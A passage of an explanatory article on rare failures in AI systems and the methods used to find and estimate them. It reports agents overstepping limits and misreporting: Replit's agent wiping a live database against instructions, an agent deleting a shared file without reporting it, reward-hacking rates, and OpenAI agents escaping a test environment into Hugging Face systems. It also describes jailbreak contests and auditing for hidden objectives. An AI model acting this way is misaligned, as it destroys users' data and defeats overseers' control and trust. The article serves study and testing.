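Choosing a checker from another company might seem the obvious precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

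p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 14.5%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues followed this pattern. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's judgements from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the joint rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one that is merely different. The study tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download,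 on fixed claims, so the figures could be quite different for a frontier model checking an agent's work.

### Pairing a reliable program with a perfect one

Burns and Littlewood describe a form of redundancy that lets engineers multiply two small probabilities. It pairs a full-featured program A with a much simpler backup B, either of which can keep the system safe. Engineers test A to estimate how often it fails. B is simple enough that it may be perfect, so they use proofs and analysis to estimate the chance that it isn't. Even if an imperfect B fails every time A does, the chance that the whole system fails is at most the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B is imperfect.

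Engineers can multiply these two probabilities because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the input. They can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because a hard input can make both fail together. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's chance of failing on a demand is at most one in a million. Testing the claim about A takes 46,000 demands without a failure, whereas testing the claim about the whole system directly would take 4.6 million. The estimates are the weak point, because one misunderstanding of the requirements could make engineers too confident about both programs.

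Sizewell B has a similar arrangement, with about 100,000 lines of code in its main protection system and a far simpler hard-wired system as backup. The method suits a reactor because shutting it down is simple and nearly always safe. It could also suit an AI agent that can access files only through a small, proven program. It helps little when an AI summarizes a contract, because no simple program can produce a correct summary to replace a faulty one.

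## Which rare failures have AI systems shown?

An AI system includes a trained model and ordinary programs that send the model requests, turn its calculations into text, and connect it to a car's steering or a company's database. Failures have started in the model, in these programs, and sometimes with the people who supervise the system.

### Three faults around a working model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults outside the model.

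One failure was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

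A separate server misconfiguration on 25 August disrupted the selection of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's answers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a few people writing in English received Thai or Chinese characters mid-answer.

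The remaining fault was in the compiler for Google's AI chips, and an earlier repair had hidden it:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token, so they added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same value. Two parts of the program could therefore disagree about which token was the most probable.
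3. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround.
4. This exposed the latent fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes, and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens.

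Anthropic's quality tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small loss of quality is also hard to measure. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, and half of the answers that would have been correct become wrong, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures chance variation, is about 1.3 points. The benchmark would need more than 60,000 questions for the fall to equal two standard errors. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added a check that can catch unexpected characters in a single answer, and promised to test quality continuously on the servers that customers use.

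In March and April 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. For one of them, Anthropic deliberately made the model reason less by default, then reversed the change.

Another fault was a typical edge case. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic meant to clear the old part once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive as a result. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning had hidden the fault in most sessions. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause. Opus 4.7 found the fault when they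 later gave it the code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The last change was a plain-English instruction telling the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply. Weeks of testing showed no harm, but broader tests later revealed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction. In an ordinary program, a limit on message length would be unlikely to make the program's other work worse.

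### Tokens that a model never learned

Some failures come from the model, including those that involve "glitch tokens", which are text fragments in a model's vocabulary that hardly ever appear in its training data.

Developers build the model's vocabulary of tokens before they train it. A program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". A username that appears often enough in the sample can also become a single token. If the developers then train the model on different text and remove the pages with that username, the model never learns what the token means, and the numbers that represent it stay close to meaningless.

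In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins looked for tokens whose embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent them, were close to the average for the whole vocabulary. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who took part in a forum where people count upwards together. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, it replied "distribute". In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo developed automatic ways to find such tokens and found them in a wide range of models.

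OpenAI's later vocabularies no longer contain that username as a single token. But the vocabulary of GPT-4o, released in 2024, included long Chinese phrases from spam and pornography websites, and the model handled some of them badly. Developers can prevent the problem by building the vocabulary from the text they will use for training. They can also test for it exhaustively, which is unusual for a fault in a learned system. GPT-3 has 50,257 tokens, so a tester can ask it to repeat each one, although testing every pair of tokens would take 2.5 billion requests.

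### From altered pictures to jailbreaks

Most of the rare inputs that make a model fail contain only familiar things. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. In a 2014 example, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples.

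This happens partly because many tiny effects can add up. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of about 150,000 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each value by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. A tester who adds random noise could therefore try millions of pictures without seeing a failure that an attacker who knows the weights can produce at once.

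Most attacks on AI systems now use words. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in such attacks. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant.

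Even if only 0.3% of attempts succeed, a system has little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, skill matters a great deal, since only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all. Successful attacks can also be reused. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) reported that contestants had broken all 50 agents in an earlier test, and that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. He counted one violation in every 25 chats. Comparing this with the 2026 figure would not show whether models have become more robust, because a chat can contain many messages.

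### Driverless cars in unusual situations

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to explain several failures to regulators. The table shows four from 2025 and 2026.

| Situation | Vehicles | Recorded events | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update in November 2025 |
| Traffic lights without power, 20 December 2025 | 829 in the affected area | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all caused by the lights | Alerts when requests for help surge, and a way to mark blackout areas |
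| A flooded road, 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | At first, only limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | 3,871 | 13 listed | Software update in June 2026 |

American drivers must wait for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. There were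 no collisions.

The regulator, NHTSA, wrote that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that October. The 12 citations therefore amount to roughly one for every 1.4 million miles. But a citation requires somebody to report the car, and most miles involve no school bus. The number of stopped buses the cars met would be a much better basis for a failure rate.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update, at least once because of human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

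In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The inquiry is meant to establish whether the later incidents came from the original fault, another fault or more human errors.

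Waymo's problem during the San Francisco blackout was mainly an overload of requests for remote help. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (2026) says these requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., roughly five hours after the first lights failed. Cars waited at intersections for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

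A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If assistants can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 70, then after an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes. Cars usually request help at different times, but a blackout makes many of them do so at once, so tests with one car or experience with smaller outages would not have shown the problem. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

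NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car on a flooded 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The car detected the danger but responded wrongly, as the software did in most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

Self-driving cars have also failed repeatedly in construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on the same day. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The cars shared the same software, so they could all make the same mistake on one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

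### Agents that destroy data

An agent with permission to change files or databases can turn a wrong conclusion into lasting damage. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it not to make further changes without his approval. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from those that customers rely on.

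The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When a file is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows can rename the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, until only the last remained. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

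These failures were serious, but two stories can't show how rare such failures are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild, a collection of public complaints, including 622 about destructive actions. This larger collection can't show how rare failures are either, because the reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The evaluation group METR keeps a smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of these cases, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some form of deception.

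Controlled tests, which have a known number of runs, show that some kinds of misbehaviour are not rare. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

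| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An agent that cheats in more than half of its test runs does not have an edge-case fault. Even Astra's 0.8% may not describe a rare failure. It is an average over 25 scenarios, so the agent could cheat one time in five in one scenario and never in the other 24. Cheating would then be common for someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

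An agent's failure rate can also depend on what other agents do. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone would miss this effect.

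Reward hacking can also do damage outside a test. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Which of these failures are new?

Many of these cases would be familiar to software engineers. Claude's routing error, the compiler fault and the bug that made Claude Code keep deleting reasoning were defects in ordinary code, like the oversized feature file that stopped Cloudflare's proxy. Once engineers found each cause, they could fix it and write a test for it. San Francisco's blackout overloaded a queue, and Gemini CLI continued after a command failed. A glitch token resembles a table entry that a programmer forgot to fill in.

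In the school-bus failure, two features that each seemed reasonable interacted badly, as happens in all large programs. But if a car's behaviour depends on learned predictions, engineers cannot list every scene in which those predictions will make it move. They can add a rule that the car must stay still, as Waymo did, but the rule works only if the car recognises the bus and its signals.

Agents add a new difficulty because they choose their own actions. When a database returns an empty result, an ordinary program follows the instructions its programmer wrote for that case, or crashes. Replit's agent could respond with any command its permissions allowed, including one its user had forbidden.

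A fluent wrong answer is less like an ordinary fault, although silent failures are much older than language models. The faulty processor core at Meta also returned wrong numbers without an error message, but engineers could calculate the right numbers and compare. With a language model, there is often no known correct answer to compare against, and a wrong answer may come with a convincing explanation.

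Both kinds of failure occurred together in April 2025 at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The program kept logging some customers out. When they asked for help, an AI support agent replied that the company allowed each subscription on only one device. No such policy existed, but the reply sounded plausible enough that some customers cancelled. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, later traced the logouts to a race condition on slow internet connections. Programmers could fix the race condition in the code, but no line of code contained the invented policy. Cursor began labelling the agent's replies as AI-generated, which warns customers to be careful but does not tell them which replies are wrong.

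## How are the rare failures of a learned system found and counted?

Testers have to look for failures in a learned system by running it on many inputs and judging the results. Reading Cursor's code, for example, would not have revealed that its support agent might invent a policy. Testers have borrowed most of their methods from software testing, with mixed success. Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen in use, and estimating that rate for a rare failure takes separate methods.

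### Counting neurons instead of branches

Fuzzers for ordinary programs keep an input if it reaches a new branch of the code. This rule gives almost no guidance for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If the tests activate 400 of a network's 1,000 units, coverage is 40%.

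DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same job and altered an image step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate units that earlier tests had missed. It used the disagreement to identify wrong outputs. It found thousands of them in 15 networks. One driving network turned left correctly on one picture but steered into the guard rail on a slightly darker copy.

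The search for disagreement might have found the same errors without coverage, so these results did not show that coverage was useful, as Li, Ma and colleagues argued in 2019. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested its usefulness directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. A likely reason is that a branch in ordinary code usually marks a case that a programmer distinguished, while a single unit in a network can respond to many unrelated things, so activating it doesn't mean the test has covered a new case.

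### Comparing answers that should agree

Metamorphic tests have transferred much better, because they compare outputs and need no theory of what happens inside the network. In *DeepTest* (2018), Tian, Pei and colleagues added artificial rain, fog and blur to road photographs and checked whether a driving network still chose nearly the same steering angle. They found thousands of errors in three networks that had done well in a public contest. However, the number of errors depends on how large a change in angle the tester decides to count as one.

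Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues developed a similar method for language in *CheckList* (2020). For example, changing a person's name in a product review should not change whether a program classes the review as favourable. In their user study, people with the tool wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so if a tester compares only one answer to each of two wordings, any difference may be due to chance. If a model makes a certain error in 2% of its answers to one wording and 10% of its answers to another, a tester needs about 140 answers to each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

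### Searching for the likeliest accident

A collision between aircraft or cars usually results from a sequence of events, and nearly all randomly simulated journeys are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a search program to control the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise or another pilot's turns. The program receives a reward for causing an accident and a penalty for each improbable disturbance.

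Suppose one route to a collision needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another needs two, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first route has a probability of 10^−6 and the second 10^−8, so the search ranks the first higher even though it needs more disturbances.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose rules came from computer optimisation. In 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Some accidents found this way are of little use to the car's developers, such as those in which a pedestrian walks into the side of the car. Later versions changed the reward to favour accidents that were the car's fault.

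Like any simulation, this one can reveal only accidents that the simulator can reproduce. The total probability of an accident can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely route to one. For example, if the most likely route has a probability of 10^−6 and 10,000 others have a probability of 10^−8 each, the others together are a hundred times as likely.

### Models that audit other models

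Metamorphic and stress tests check a rule or look for an accident that somebody has described. A model may behave oddly in a conversation without breaking any written rule. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used language models as auditors to look for such behaviour. The auditor receives a short instruction, acts as a user over many turns, and often presents the tested model with invented files and tools as if they were real. Another model then reads the transcripts and flags the worrying ones.

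Researchers measure how well auditing works by hiding a flaw in a model and letting auditors look for it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an agent found the hidden objective of one such model in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the figure rose to 42%. An agent that held many short conversations found seven of ten planted quirks.

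Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. In these tests, models playing the part of company agents sometimes tried to report their employer for plainly harmless things, such as putting sugar in sweets. A person writing a list of tests beforehand would probably not have thought to check for this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, containing 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, for comparing auditors. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help an auditing agent that had to decide when to use them. Success also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about all these success rates. Flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

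Auditors can't reliably estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, because they choose conversations that are likely to provoke failures. If an auditor sees a behaviour in 5 of 100 conversations, its rate among ordinary users could be thousands of times lower.

### The chance hidden behind a safe answer

If 1,000 queries produce no failure, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That calculation treats each answer as a pass or fail. But a language model's answers are partly random, so a query that received a safe answer could have received a harmful one.

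*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 10^−3 and one with 10^−12 will both nearly always pass a single test, although the first is a billion times as risky. Small elicitation probabilities can add up over many queries, so a failure may be likely overall even if no single query is likely to cause one.

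Sampling thousands of answers to every query would take a lot of computation, so most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. The model supplies the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.001. This method is quick, but it leaves out every other wording that would be equally harmful.

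### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

An evaluation of 1,000 queries can show roughly how risky the one-in-1,000 query is. Jones and colleagues wanted to know about the one-in-100,000 query without testing that many. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

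log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. By definition, one query in n scores above ψₙ, so S(ψₙ) is 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it.)

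Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−5. If ψ follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −5, so the factor is 5/6.

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10^−5 | Measured |
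| 10,000 | 4.17 | 6.8 × 10^−5 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 3.4 × 10^−4 | Forecast |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be 98%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that in larger evaluations, which forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

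Some of the forecasts must have been very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others were off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so most of these large errors were probably in forecasts of probabilities too small to matter.

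In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But 500 samples can hardly detect an elicitation probability much below 1 in 500, so this test provides little evidence about very rare behaviour. None of the experiments extrapolated across more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

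### When the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecast on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

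The forecast may be wrong because the line bends beyond the measured scores, or because the evaluation contains no example of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the system fail half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, while 100,000 prompts in use will include about ten. In the table's example, the forecast would be 3.4 × 10^−4, when the true figure is at least 0.5. No calculation based on the other prompts can correct this if they carry no information about the trick.

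This probably explains why the forecast did better in the original study. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries about a substance from one instruction, so the evaluation and the larger set contained much the same kinds of query. Queries from real users vary far more.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it. In a password game and a simple navigation task, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 60 and 14. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on toxic prompts about threefold. They acknowledge the obvious danger that a model can lower its risk score without becoming safer. Their score for the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, whereas the model had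 leaked the password 388 times before training.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities to start from, and measuring a small one by direct sampling is slow. Importance sampling is a standard statistical way to reduce the work. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered one does, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

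(1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful answer with a probability of 10^−4 and the altered model writes it with a probability of 0.1. Each occurrence in the altered model's output then has a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. The harmful answer will appear about 50 times in 500 answers from the altered model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 10^−4, which matches the original model's probability. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing the harmful answer.

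*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used this method to estimate how often models give harmful answers. The estimates generally agreed with direct counts but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct counts came from 10,000 answers per query, so they are also unreliable for probabilities much below 1 in 1,000.

Angell and colleagues also used direct sampling to test five models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They took one answer generated by always picking the most probable token, and then 10,000 answers generated with the usual random sampling.

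| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

There were more than 15 million answers, too many for people to read, so another language model judged them. Suppose this judge wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful. If a model gave 10,000 answers to a request, all of them harmless, there would still be a 63% chance that the judge labeled at least one as harmful. The judge's errors alone could then produce a figure of 63%, not far below Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

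The results for Olmo suggest that the judge did better than that. It flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if false alarms were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 answers. At the same rate, about 68% of Llama's requests would still have produced a harmful answer, compared with the 74% that were flagged. This argument fails if the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's style of writing. A person could settle this with fairly little work by reading one flagged answer for each request.

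The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. A probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

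### Which estimator should a tester use?

A rare failure can also come from a rare input, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. In a 2024 project at ARC, an AI safety research organisation, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a small language model produce a given token. The true probabilities were between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

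"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. It compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One extrapolation method splits the activity for each input into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and pairs each first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 inputs into about four billion artificial combinations, some of which produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling.

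*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated the probability as zero. ARC's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero, so ARC adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know.

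Parulekar and Liu used a score that stays finite and added their own method, which breaks a rare event into more frequent steps. An event with a probability of 10^−6 can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method did best on two of the three models when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, ARC's recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer to overestimate.

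ARC remains interested in extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding examples of the failure. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input and misbehaves only if the hash is one particular number. Nobody could find such an input, but anyone who treats the hash as random can calculate how often one will occur.

### Failures that the altered model doesn't reproduce

Importance sampling can also go wrong when the altered model fails often but in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, with a total probability of 10^−4.

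| Form of failure | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered model | Weight of each occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^−5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 9 × 10^−5 | 10^−6 | 90 |

A tester who takes 500 answers from the altered model will almost certainly see form A about 50 times and form B never. The estimate is then 10^−5, which is ten times too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the sample. If B does appear once, it adds 90/500 and raises the estimate to 18%, which is 1,800 times too high. The method is right on average over very many repetitions, but a tester normally runs it only once.

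*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied how often a model wrote insecure code, such as a comparison of two secret values whose running time could reveal something about them. Importance sampling estimated this rate from programs written by an altered version of the model. Where the altered model wrote none of the original's failing programs, one estimate was about 75 times too low and another was 11 times too high.

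One method measures the failure rate in altered versions of the model that fail often, then extends the trend back to the original model. With about 1,000 checked answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. But where the altered model reproduced nearly all the failures, importance sampling was usually closer, and one of the extrapolated estimates was five times too high.

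Pernice and Aranguri had used a similar extrapolation earlier in 2026 and reported needing up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. Their task was easier than estimating a rate accurately, though, because the method only had to distinguish harmful requests that a model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not answer in that many tries.

Another way to avoid the problem is to sample only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals while it writes many answers at once. They copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Copies split the weight of the original answer equally, so if an answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 1/1,000. In a test on toxic stories,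 the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but a version with a poor guide for choosing what to copy was less efficient.

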